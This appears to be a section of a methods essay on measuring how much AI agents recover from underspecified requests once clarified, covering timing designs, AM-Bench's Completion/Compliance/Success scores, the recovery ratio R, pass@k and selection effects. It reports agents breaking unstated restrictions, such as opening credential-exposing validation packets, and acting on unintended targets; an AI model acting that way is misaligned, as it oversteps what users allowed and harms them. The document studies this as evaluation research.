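However, the scores aren't necessarily upper bounds. An agent that detects that the header colour is missing can leave the headers until last, so it has nothing to undo when the answer arrives halfway through, whereas an agent that missed the gap may already have coloured the headers grey on every sheet. To separate the effect of working on a false assumption from the effect of waiting, an evaluator could add a line to some of the cut requests saying that the header colour will follow. Any improvement over the ordinary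 late clarification would be the loss caused by the false assumption.

### Setting the timing in an evaluation

The simplest design compares clarifying before the first action with clarifying at one or two later points. Gulati and colleagues had no clarification at the start, so they used the full condition for the starting value, which mixes the effect of delay with the effect of wording. Later points should be far enough apart to fall on different actions, and a report should give them as action numbers as well as percentages. Wu and colleagues repeated their experiment with insertion points at fixed numbers of tokens and found similar trends, a useful check on whether the choice of unit affects the results.

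Percentages are still a rough guide to commitment. Thirty per cent of the way through, one agent may have only read files while another has rewritten several. An evaluator could instead time the clarification by an event, such as the agent's first attempt to change a file. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a system that intercepts a coding agent's first request to edit source code and gives the agent a repair plan before the edit goes through. Comparing clarifications given just before and just after the first edit would test commitment more directly than comparing those given at 30% and 50%.

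Whichever points the evaluator chooses for the clarification, the runs should share the same beginning. Zou and colleagues do this by replaying one recorded run, so a late clarification can't look worse just because the agent in that run happened to start badly. For the same reason, every average, including the bare and full scores, should cover the same combinations of task and model. The evaluator must also decide what happens when an agent finishes before its clarification is due. Reopening the task gives the agent a second attempt, while leaving it closed turns the run into another bare run.

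Extra chances to work on a task can outweigh the effect of getting information late. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models the same software features either all at once or in stages. The models completed 40.3% of the tasks all at once and 51.6% in stages, and GPT-6 Astra went from 59.0% to 68.9%. Each new message gave the agent another full session to work on the code, so the gain doesn't show that late information is better. An evaluator can limit this effect by fixing the total number of actions. But an agent that gets its answer late then has fewer actions left for repairs, so it is also worth running a sample of tasks that fixes the number of actions after the clarification instead of the total.

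A message can also affect the score just by interrupting the model. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), a neutral clarification that changed neither the task nor the correct answer lowered accuracy by 4.43 points. Sending the "Please continue" control at each insertion point would show how much of a late clarification's effect comes from the interruption.

If a late clarification recovers little of the lost performance, the evaluator can restart some of the runs from scratch with the complete request, allowing only as many actions as the agent had left when the clarification arrived. A much higher score after the restart would mean that the earlier work was getting in the way. If the restarted runs also fail, the agent probably had too few actions left to do the task.

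## Deciding what counts as a recovered task

Suppose an agent gets clarification, colours a workbook's headers sky blue as requested, and opens a confidential salary file that the user had put off limits. An evaluator who checks only the workbook would count the task as recovered, even though the agent broke a rule. The recovery figure also depends on whether half-finished work earns credit and whether one success in several runs is enough.

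*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark for web agents, gave full credit only when an agent finished a task and followed the policies stated for it. Fewer than two thirds of the finished tasks were completed without breaking a policy. A shortened request may omit such a policy, and the evaluator then has to decide whether the policy still applies.

### Completion, compliance and success

AM-Bench, which Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, scores finished work and respect for limits separately. Of its 48 tasks, 28 are adapted from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 20 come from *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model, selects its input text and carries out its tool calls.

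Each task has a full version and six underspecified ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Context means the files, sources and operating details that the work requires, and constraints are limits on what the agent may open or change. Huang and colleagues ran every pairing of five models and four harnesses three times on each version, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each run was limited to five minutes, and nobody answered the agents' questions.

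A run passes Completion if it produces the required output or final state and takes the required steps. It passes Compliance if the log of its actions shows that it broke no restrictions. Success requires both. Runs in all seven conditions are graded against the full version of the task, so a run can fail Compliance by breaking a restriction that was not in its request.

| Condition | Completion | Compliance | Success |
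|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents without a goal mostly followed the constraints but failed to finish. Agents without the constraints finished as often as fully informed ones, but none of their 2,880 runs succeeded. Those runs show the largest loss in the benchmark when scored by Success but no loss when scored by Completion, so an evaluator who used only Completion would find nothing for a clarification to recover.

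One weakness of Completion is that it checks steps a user may not care about. In a task on website access logs, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed the output checks, but the run failed Completion because the agent had not listed its tools first and had opened a preview dashboard. In a sales-report task, both cut-context versions drop the instruction to list the tools. If the evaluator still requires that step, an agent could fail after producing the right report, and part of the measured loss would be unrelated to the user's work.

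### Breaking a rule that nobody stated

Several benchmark auditors would call the zero for missing constraints a marking error. OpenAI counts tests for unstated features as defects. In one of its examples, the request describes a single missing solution to an equation, but the tests also cover two other problems that the developers fixed at the same time. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a specification asks for support for JSON and CSV files, an evaluator may test with a JSON file the agent has never seen, but must not require YAML support. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise accepts a checker only if it tests exactly what the task declares.

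However, people rely on limits they never state. Someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't expect to lose active projects or files that have no backup. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, wrote 205 scenarios of this kind for a simulated iPhone and failed agents that crossed the unstated limit. To keep the scenarios fair, they required that an agent be able to discover the limit by looking around and that expert reviewers agree that users in general would share the expectation.

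In *TestJack*, an audit of coding benchmarks, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a middle position. They hold an agent to what the prompt states or clearly implies. When an implied requirement is ambiguous, they record a defect in the prompt and let the agent's pass stand. One prompt asked for output to a named file without making clear that the name might contain a colon. Many solutions couldn't handle such a name, and Yao and colleagues treated this as a defect in the prompt.

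These positions are more compatible than they seem, because an evaluator can use a failing mark either to judge the model or to measure what the user lost. Judging the model by it is fair only if the model could have known the rule. But a user whose credentials leak has lost something whoever is at fault, and measuring that loss requires the same requirements in every condition, since otherwise the bare and full scores describe different tasks. A recovery experiment should therefore apply the full standard throughout, but the evaluator shouldn't attribute a low bare score to carelessness if the cut request looked complete.

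AM-Bench's missing-constraint versions are harder to defend, because they can do more than leave out a rule. In one task, the agent has to find three meeting slots and draft an invitation. The full request forbids access to validation packets, and the description of the tool that fetches them includes a warning that the tool exposes protected credentials and isn't needed. The missing-constraint version drops both the ban and the warning, and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction fails Compliance, and it can't discover the danger until it has opened the packet.

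The guidelines for writing these versions allowed such encouragement, so other tasks may contain it too. The 0.0% is therefore poor evidence of how often agents break unstated limits in ordinary use. A cleaner test would remove the ban from the request, add no encouragement, and leave the tool's warning where a careful agent would see it.

### Wrong actions and unfinished work

Sometimes the missing fact is which object the agent should act on. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 69 kinds of software-operations task, such as deleting an old branch of code, with 32 wordings of each. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did the intended thing to the intended object and nothing more. When the wording left several possible targets instead of naming one exactly, the share of runs in which agents acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%, but the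 share of those runs that were safe successes fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. A score that counted any plausible action as a success would have missed most of this drop.

Ji and colleagues also don't count every run without an action as a failure. They sort such runs by whether the agent asked a question, refused, or stopped after an analysis or a plan. AM-Bench's Completion score doesn't make this distinction. When GLM-5.3 ran in the Codex harness, 112 of 141 runs with missing goals broke no rule but left the task unfinished. All 112 score zero, although the agent asked for clarification in 55 of them and might have finished those tasks if it had received a reply.

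Partial credit also changes the figure. Say the workbook has four checks: the file name, the choice of sheet, the colour and the centring. An agent passes all four with the complete request and two with the cut one. After a clarification, it fixes the colour but forgets the centring. It has recovered half of the loss if the score is the share of checks passed, but none of it if only complete success counts. The two scores can differ widely in practice: GPT-5.2-pro, the best model in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test, met 72.7% of the criteria on average but all of them in 48.3% of scenarios.

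Pu and colleagues report both complete success and the share of checkpoints passed, which is useful for long tasks that agents rarely finish. But many checkpoints don't depend on the missing information, so clarification doesn't affect whether an agent passes them. An evaluator who wants to give partial credit could count only the checkpoints that depend on the missing information.

A stricter standard counts a task as recovered only if the agent succeeds in every run. On AM-Bench's cut versions, agents in the Codex harness had a higher rate of succeeding at least once in three runs than agents in NullClaw (36.1% against 28.1%), but a lower rate of succeeding in all three (9.7% against 12.1%).

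### Estimating recovery without answering questions

AM-Bench has no gold condition and no simulated user. Huang and colleagues instead estimate what answers would have been worth to the agents that asked for them. GPT-5.5 read the record of each run and set *C* to 1 if the agent had explicitly asked for information or permission at least once, and to 0 otherwise. The researchers audited these labels. *J*, which stood for the joined-message score earlier, is here 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. *F* is the average Success of the three full runs with the same task, model and harness. The estimated score of a run is

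(1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*.

A run without a question keeps its own result, and a run with one gets the average of the matching full runs.

At AM-Bench's rates, the agent would ask a question in 318 of 1,000 runs with missing goals. About 15 of those 318 would succeed anyway, as would 110 of the other 682, which gives the observed success rate of 12.5%. The full runs that match the 318 succeed 80.3% of the time, so the method counts 255 successes among the 318 instead of 15. This raises the total to 365, or 36.5%. The published figure is 36.6% because it uses unrounded numbers.

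With missing constraints, the agent asks in only 49 runs of 1,000, and none of them succeeds. The matching full runs succeed 64.8% of the time. Applying that rate to the 49 runs adds 32 successes and raises the score from 0.0% to 3.2%. A run with a question gains about 75 points when the goal is missing and about 65 when the constraints are, so the total is small mainly because agents rarely asked about constraints. For the other four kinds of cut, the estimated gain is between 3 and 10 points.

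### Whether an answered run matches a full one

The method assumes that an agent that gets an answer late performs as well as one that knew everything from the start. The experiments on split and delayed information make this doubtful. Even an agent that has the answers from the start may do worse than it would on the original task. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) altered everyday app tasks so that agents had to consult a user. With all the user's answers in its prompt, GPT-5.5 solved 78.1% of the altered tasks, compared with 85.3% of the originals, though some alterations also added steps, which may explain part of the gap.

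The assumption looks weakest for missing constraints. Agents asked in 4.9% of those runs, and the substitution raised Compliance by 4.7 points. An increase that large is possible only if agents also broke a restriction in nearly every run where they asked. If they opened the credentials before asking, no answer could undo the violation, and the true Success rate would be close to zero instead of 3.2%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate doesn't carry earlier violations forward, but the averages don't show how many violations came before the question.

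The estimate also gives full credit for any question about the task, even if it isn't about the missing fact. In the full condition, where nothing was missing, agents in NullClaw still asked questions 6.3 percentage points more often than the rest. Some of their questions about cut requests probably would not have drawn out the missing fact.

Codex ran in a non-interactive mode and no agent ever received a reply, so the models may have asked questions less often than they would with a person present. This may have lowered the estimate.

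These assumptions let the method work without a simulated user. When Chen and colleagues changed the model that played the user, GPT-5.5's score on AppWorld-UL ranged from 39.2% to 44.5%, and Bao and colleagues found a wider range when they changed the user's manner. Such choices can't affect AM-Bench's estimate. Anyone with records of matching full and cut runs can also compute the estimate without running anything new.

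This makes the method useful for comparing how much different systems could gain from the questions they already ask, but less reliable for estimating how much they would actually recover. To check the estimate, an evaluator could take a sample of the runs in which the agent asked a question, resume each one from that question with the gold clarification as the reply, and compare the results with *F*. The score should still count any restriction the agent broke before asking.

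### Rankings of models and harnesses

The table gives each model's average Success across the four harnesses, and each harness's average across the five models. The full scores are averages of the figures Huang and colleagues publish for the 20 model-harness pairings.

| | Full | Cut versions | Estimate with answers | Cut runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% | 26.5% | 13.2% |
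| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% | 35.5% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 32.4% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 30.1% | 18.2% |
| **Harnesses** | | | | |
| Codex | 81.0% | 22.2% | 29.6% | 10.7% |
| NanoBot | 79.9% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| NullClaw | 76.1% | 19.9% | 36.0% | 26.6% |
| OpenClaw | 69.2% | 20.7% | 25.8% | 8.5% |

The two GPT models come first and second with complete requests and fourth and fifth with cut ones. Their lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash with complete requests is two points or less, which is too small to be very meaningful. The reversal is clearer against GLM-5.3, which GPT-5.6 Sol beat by 15 points with complete requests and trailed by almost 7 with cut ones. Speed explains part of DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score, since 17.5% of its runs with cut requests reached the five-minute limit unfinished, compared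 with 0.3% for V4 Flash.

Pu and colleagues saw a similar change on their small set of tasks from TheAgentCompany. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 did best with complete requests, but GPT-5.2 did best when information was removed from the requests, whether or not it could ask a user questions.

The ranking of models also depends on which score is used. With ambiguous constraints, DeepSeek V4 Flash's task completion rate was 5.0 points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its Success score was 12.7 points lower because it broke more rules.

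The NullClaw harness moves from third place on the cut versions to first in the estimate because its agents asked two to three times as often as those in the other harnesses. It also accounts for nearly all the variation in asking between harnesses. Without it, how often agents ask depends more on the model than on the harness. But Ji and colleagues found that the harness clearly mattered for one model. Codex-5.1-mini asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source one. They suspect that the Codex harness makes asking a more obvious option.

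No harness is best for every model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's Success on the cut versions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but NanoBot with GLM-5.3 had the highest score of all 20 pairings, at 30.6%. Harnesses also affect models differently when requests are complete. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat a MiniMax model on 45 software repairs in Codex and lost to it in OpenCode. *SciWorkBench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific work, concludes that a model's score means little unless the report names the harness.

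A recovery figure describes a model and harness together, so the evaluator should keep the harness and its settings the same in every condition. With NullClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 50.2 points when Huang and colleagues cut the requests, and they estimate that it recovered 27.2 of those points, or 54%. With OpenClaw, the same model lost 17.8 points and recovered an estimated 0.4, or about 2%.

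## Computing recovery from the scores

After grading the runs, an evaluator has an average score for each condition. U is the bare score, F is the full score, and X is the score in whichever clarified condition the evaluator ran (gold, required-asking or free-asking). Evaluators commonly combine these scores in four ways, and papers have used the word "recover" for more than one of them.

| Figure | Formula | What it measures |
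|---|---|---|
| Gain | X − U | Extra tasks solved, in percentage points |
| Relative gain | (X − U)/U | The gain as a percentage of the bare score |
| Share of full performance | X/F | The clarified score as a percentage of the full score |
| Share of the gap recovered (R) | (X − U)/(F − U) | The gain as a percentage of the loss from the missing information |

### Three models on MCP-Atlas

Pu and colleagues' main MCP-Atlas results suit this comparison because each of the 100 cut requests comes from a different task, so the bare and full scores cover the same tasks equally. The scores are pass@3, and X is the free-asking score.

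| Model | U | X | F | Gain | Relative gain | Share of full | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 78 | 100 | 31 | 66% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 74 | 100 | 32 | 76% | 74% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 71 | 87 | 32 | 82% | 82% | 67% |

Opus has the highest final score and Sonnet the highest R. The three gains are almost equal, but Sonnet had only 48 points to recover, compared with 53 for Opus and 58 for GPT-5.2. (The two full scores of 100 result from the way Pu and colleagues selected tasks.)

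R is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, the main table shows a gain of 26 points, which makes R 48%, but a breakdown of the same results shows a gain of 31 points, which makes R 57%. The published five-model average of 73% is consistent only with the larger gain.

The final score is the figure needed to choose a model for users who leave out details but will answer questions, and it favors Opus. The gain is needed to decide whether to let a model ask questions at all, because it lets someone weigh 31 more solved tasks in every 100 against the interruptions.

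The relative gain is the increase in success divided by the bare score, so it can look huge when the bare score is low. On the outcome-critical MCP-Atlas requests, Opus went from 14% to 70%, a relative gain of 400% and an R of 65%. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 71% on the outcome-critical SWE-Bench Pro requests, so its relative gain is undefined.

The share of full performance shows how close the user gets to the result of a complete request, but it also counts tasks the model would have solved without clarification. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share is 82% on both SWE-Bench Pro, where having a user available didn't change its score, and MCP-Atlas, where it recovered two thirds of the gap.

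R measures the share of the performance lost to ambiguity that clarification recovered. Its main advantage is that it depends less on the mix of tasks than the other measures do. If Pu and colleagues had added 100 requests that Opus solves in every condition, its gain would have fallen from 31 points to 15.5, its relative gain would have fallen from 66% to 21%, and its share of full performance would have risen from 78% to 89%. R would still have been 58%. Adding 100 impossible requests instead would have halved the gain and left relative gain, share of full performance and R unchanged.

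Researchers also use this formula in weak-to-strong training, where a weak model supplies the training labels for a stronger one, and call it "performance gap recovered". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the measure to a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, where it was a headline result, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week, and a team of Claude agents later reached 97%. The percentage doesn't show how large the gap was.

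Computing R also requires a full condition, which some experiments lack. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could turn incomplete research ideas into working code. On 20 ideas, the share of programs that passed every test rose from 45% to 85% when the model also received a description of the gap and its resolution. The gain is 40 points, and the relative gain is 89%. Without F, we can only put a lower bound on R. A full score can't exceed 100%, so if there was a gap, the model recovered at least 40/55, or 73%, of it. This bound is itself uncertain because the gain represents only eight more successes.

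### Three meanings of "recover" in Ambig-SWE

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report several percentages for the gain from requiring models to ask questions in Ambig-SWE. Their abstract gives improvements of "up to 74% over the non-interactive settings". This must be a relative gain rather than a gain in percentage points, because no model solved as many as 74% of the issues after asking questions.

In their results section, they report that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 "recover up to 80%" of what the models achieve with the original issue, which is a share of full performance. In a summary a page later, they write that the same models recover up to 80% of "the performance gap", which would be R. For a model that still falls short of its full score, the two are equal only if the bare score is zero, and otherwise R is lower.

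The published percentages limit how high R could have been. If *s* is the share of full performance and *g* the relative gain, then U/F = *s*/(1 + *g*), and substituting this into the formula for R gives

R = *sg*/(1 + *g* − *s*).

A model with an *s* of 0.80 and a *g* of 0.74 would have an R of 63%. R rises with both *s* and *g*, and the largest relative gain was 74%, so neither Sonnet 3.5 nor Haiku 3.5 can have recovered more than about 63% of its gap.

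The difference is larger for Deepseek-v2, which reached 59% of its full performance. It solved about 7.3% of issues after asking questions, so its full score was about 12.3%. When it didn't obtain file locations, it solved 4.6%, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues say was below its bare score. It therefore recovered at most about a third of the gap between its bare and full scores.

### When the gap is zero, negative or small

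R is unreliable when there is little or no gap to recover. Most of the ways this can happen appear in the timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues.

When MCP-Atlas requests lacked a constraint, the full and bare scores were both 0.12. The earliest clarification raised the score to 0.17, but R is undefined because it would be 0.05 divided by zero. More decimal places wouldn't help, because the full and bare averages can each include up to four more combinations of request and model than the 23 in the clarified conditions. If the full score were 3 successes out of 25 and the bare score 3 out of 26, both would round to 0.12 and R would be about 1,270%. Swapping the two scores would make R about −1,170%. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) describes the same problem with this formula in studies of models' internal workings, and reports its percentages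 only in the appendix.

A negative gap is easier to miss because it can produce a plausible result. On SWE-Bench Pro requests that lacked context, the full score was 0.67 and the bare score 0.75. A clarification halfway through gave 0.67, so

R = (0.67 − 0.75)/(0.67 − 0.75) = 100%,

although the score had fallen. The earliest clarification raised the score to 0.92, and its R is −213%. When the gap is negative, R rewards harm and penalises improvement. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the measure invalid in this situation, and an evaluator should leave it blank and show the scores. With only 12 combinations, this gap may come from a single result, and Gulati and colleagues attribute it to chance. A large negative gap would be a reason to check whether the complete requests are badly written.

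When the gap is positive, a negative R means that the model scored lower with the clarification than in the bare condition. On MCP-Atlas requests that lacked an input, the latest clarification gave a score of 0.25, compared with 0.33 in the bare condition and 0.57 in the full one. The score fell by a third of the gap, so R is −33%.

R exceeds 100% when the score after clarification is higher than the full score. On SWE-Bench Pro requests that lacked an input, the earliest clarification raised the score from 0.63 to 1.00, while the full score was 0.83, so R is 185%. This could be due to chance, but Gulati and colleagues suggest that a short message such as "the target format is CSV" may stand out more than the same fact inside a long request.

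Capping results at 100% would bias the average downwards. If clarification recovers the whole gap and two experiments measure 70% and 130%, their average is 100%, which is correct. Capping the second result would lower the average to 85%.

GPT-5.2's result on SWE-Bench Pro shows why a figure above 100% needs investigation. Its score rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask questions, and its full score was 88%, so R is 116%. In a summary on Scale's website, Pu and colleagues describe this as full recovery. The breakdown by class shows that the answers contributed little to the excess. GPT-5.2 solved all 34 divergent requests with or without a user, but only 84% of the complete tasks they came from. On the outcome-critical requests, where it needed the answers, it scored 71% with a user, just below its full score of 72%.

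The bare and full averages on SWE-Bench Pro also weight tasks differently, because the 100 cut requests come from 75 tasks. A task with two cut versions counts twice in the bare average and once in the full average. Counting its full result once for each cut version would make the two averages comparable.

R divides by the gap, so even a positive gap can be too small to use. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) first checks whether the confidence interval for a ratio's denominator excludes zero, and reports the ratio only if it does. A stricter rule of thumb comes from medicine, where a similar ratio measures how much of a treatment's effect a substitute outcome captures. According to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, that ratio's confidence intervals are wide unless the whole effect exceeds about four standard errors (the typical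 size of the chance variation in an estimate).

If we treat the full and bare scores as independent, the gaps for the three models on MCP-Atlas are between 8 and 12 standard errors. None of the gaps in Gulati and colleagues' table exceeds 2.7 standard errors, including the gap for missing goals on MCP-Atlas, where the earliest clarification appeared to recover 95% of the loss. Pairing the scores by task would probably make the estimates more precise, but not enough to make the exact percentages reliable.

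*Loyalty Capture* (2026), which evaluates ways to reduce sycophancy in models, estimates one reduction at 75%, with a wide interval from about −90% to 256%. It recommends reporting the difference in percentage points, which stays stable when the denominator is close to zero.

R can be high even when the improvement is trivial. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* warns that another medical ratio can be large even when the effects are too small to matter to patients. Opus recovered 100% of its gap on the benign MCP-Atlas requests (two extra tasks) and 65% on the outcome-critical ones (28 extra tasks).

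### Success in one run or in several

Changing the success measure can change R as much as changing the model. Suppose runs are independent and every task has a 30% chance of success per run in the bare condition, 60% after clarification and 80% in the full condition. If *p* is the chance that one run succeeds, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, and the chance that all three succeed is *p*³.

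| Measure | U | X | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 30.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 60% |
| pass@3 | 65.7% | 93.6% | 99.2% | 83% |
| pass^3 | 2.7% | 21.6% | 51.2% | 39% |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Pass@3 moves high success rates close to 100%, so the remaining gap between X and F almost disappears. Pass^3 moves low rates close to zero, which hides much of the improvement from U to X.

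Pass@3 especially inflates R for a model that asks only some of the time. Suppose a model always succeeds with a complete request, but with an ambiguous one it asks for clarification in a third of its runs and succeeds in exactly those runs. Its R is 33% for single runs, 70% under pass@3 and 4% under pass^3. The 70% poorly describes an agent that leaves its user without a usable result two times out of three.

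The average score alone isn't enough to convert between these measures. If 30% of tasks always succeed in the bare condition, 60% after clarification and 80% in the full condition, and the rest always fail, then R is 60% under all three measures. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a less extreme example, in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, an average of 35%. Applying the pass@3 formula to that average gives 73%, but applying it to each task and then averaging gives 61%.

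The calculation therefore has to start with the number of successes on each task. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced pass^k, gives these estimates for a task with *c* successes in *n* runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Ten runs contain 120 possible groups of three. If six of the runs succeeded, 4 groups contain no successes and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 96.7% and pass^3 is 16.7%. Putting the observed 60% success rate into the simpler formulas gives 93.6% for pass@3 and 21.6% for pass^3. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that this shortcut tends to underestimate pass@k and overestimate pass^k.

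*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass@k as an optimistic bound on what an agent can do and pass^k as a pessimistic one. Recovery experiments should first report the single-run success rate, which is the average share of runs that succeed, because users normally want a request to work the first time. Experiments that already have three runs per request, such as LHAW, could report it without new runs. Pass^3 is worth adding for work that an agent will repeat unattended, and pass@3 for work where someone can easily check several attempts and keep the best.

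### Averaging R or pooling the scores

An evaluator can compute R for each task or group of tasks and average the results, or average the scores first and compute R once. GPT-5.2's results on MCP-Atlas show how much the value of R can differ between the two methods. The table gives the number of requests GPT-5.2 solved at least once in three runs.

| Class | Bare | With a user | Full | Gain | Gap | R |
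|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 7 | 38 | 50 | 31 | 43 | 72% |
| Divergent | 16 | 19 | 30 | 3 | 14 | 21% |
| Benign | 19 | 17 | 20 | −2 | 1 | −200% |
| All | 42 | 74 | 100 | 32 | 58 | 55% |

The average of the three class figures is about −35%, although the model solved 32 more requests when it could ask questions. The benign class had only one request to recover, so a loss of two there outweighs a gain of 34 in the other two classes. The pooled figure of 55% is the total gain divided by the total gap. This equals the average of the class figures weighted by each class's gap, which gives the benign class a weight of 1/58.

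Averaging R over individual requests is even worse. Each request scores either 0 or 1 here, so R is undefined for the 42 requests that GPT-5.2 solved in the bare condition. Excluding them would also leave out any losses, meaning requests that it solved without a user but failed with one. The benign class contains at least two losses, so GPT-5.2 must have recovered at least 34 of the 58 requests with a gap to reach a net gain of 32. The average over those 58 would therefore be at least 59%, compared with 55% when the losses are included.

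Some evaluators will still want an average that weights every task equally, perhaps because they have many runs of each, and they will need a rule for tasks without a gap. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of whether language models can forecast training runs, had the same problem with a ratio of forecasting errors, whose denominator was zero in 17 of the study's 150 reinforcement-learning runs. The study excluded those runs for every forecasting method rather than replace the zeros with a small constant, which would have produced enormous ratios. A recovery experiment should likewise exclude the same tasks for every model and report separately how clarification changed the scores on them.

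Pooling can be misleading when the groups are very different. When the goal was missing, the earliest clarification in Gulati and colleagues' experiment recovered 95% of the gap on MCP-Atlas, 108% on SWE-Bench Pro and −13% on TheAgentCompany. Pooling all three gives about 72%, which describes none of them well. R should be pooled within each benchmark and reported separately.

### What to report

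A report should give the three scores first, because readers can compute all four figures from them. It should also name the clarified condition and the success measure, and state the number of tasks and the number of runs per task. Next it should give the gain in percentage points, then R with the size of the gap. If the gap's confidence interval includes zero, the report should give the gain and leave out R.

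For Sonnet 4.5, the result would read: "On 100 MCP-Atlas requests with three runs each, pass@3 was 39% without clarification, 71% when the model could ask a simulated user, and 87% with complete requests. Clarification closed 32 points of the 48-point gap, or 67%." Publishing the number of successes for each task and condition would let other researchers compute R for single runs or exclude tasks they consider faulty.

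## Separating recovery from chance and selection

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a cut request in any one run without clarification. It will fail all of its first three runs 34% of the time (0.7³), and an evaluator who sees only those failures may conclude that the task can't be done without the missing detail. Yet three fresh runs would include at least one success 66% of the time. If a simulated user is available during the fresh runs, that success looks like recovery, even if the agent asks nothing.

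Requests chosen because the agent failed them tend to score better when rerun, even without clarification. This effect is called regression to the mean. Some of the requests are hard, but others failed through bad luck, which usually doesn't repeat. The size of the rebound depends on the mix. For example, suppose a detail is removed from each of 100 requests, making half of them impossible and leaving the agent a 30% chance of solving each of the others per run. About 67 requests will fail three times in a row. In three more runs without clarification, the agent will solve about 11 of those 67 (17%) at least once.

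Regression to the mean also lowers high scores. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared accuracy on individual questions between successive versions of a model. Accuracy mostly rose on questions where the older version had scored low and fell on those where it had scored high. Regression to the mean explained only part of the change, since some subjects improved in one model family and declined in another.

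Recovery experiments are especially exposed to this problem because evaluators often run models on the tasks to decide which ones to keep.

### GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro

LHAW labels a cut request outcome-critical if every trial run fails, divergent if only some succeed, and benign if all succeed. The table shows pass@3 on the SWE-Bench Pro requests, first without a user and then with one.

| Model | Outcome-critical (31) | Divergent (34) | Benign (35) |
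|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% → 48% | 88% → 85% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% → 35% | 82% → 91% | 94% → 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% → 52% | 88% → 74% | 89% → 91% |

GPT-5.2's entire 22-point gain comes from the 31 outcome-critical requests. Its scores without a user exactly match the scores that the labeling runs must have had to produce these labels. Pu and colleagues may therefore have used the same runs to label the requests and to compute GPT-5.2's score without a user.

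New runs would be unlikely to reproduce this pattern. If GPT-5.2 had even a 5% chance of solving each outcome-critical request in a given run, it would have less than a 1% chance of failing all 31 in all three new runs. It had solved each divergent request in only one or two of three runs. With a 50% chance per run, it would have about a 1% chance of solving all 34 at least once in three new runs, and with a two-thirds chance per run, 28%. No model shows the same all-or-nothing pattern on the other two benchmarks.

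One set of runs probably served both purposes, but the appendix and code don't confirm this. According to the appendix, the published terminal states come from the pass@3 "evaluation runs", which is consistent with reuse. For TheAgentCompany, the main README in Pu and colleagues' code release includes a new bare run after filtering, but it doesn't specify one for SWE-Bench Pro. Reusing the labelling runs also wouldn't explain why GPT-5.2 solved all 69 divergent and benign requests when it had a user, because those runs can't have been the labelling runs.

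If it is right, GPT-5.2's bare score of zero is too low. The other models solved 26–45% of the same 31 requests without a user. At those rates, GPT-5.2 would have solved 8 to 14 of them unaided, and its gain would fall from 22 requests to between 8 and 14. Its bare score would probably be lower than theirs, though, because these were requests it had failed.

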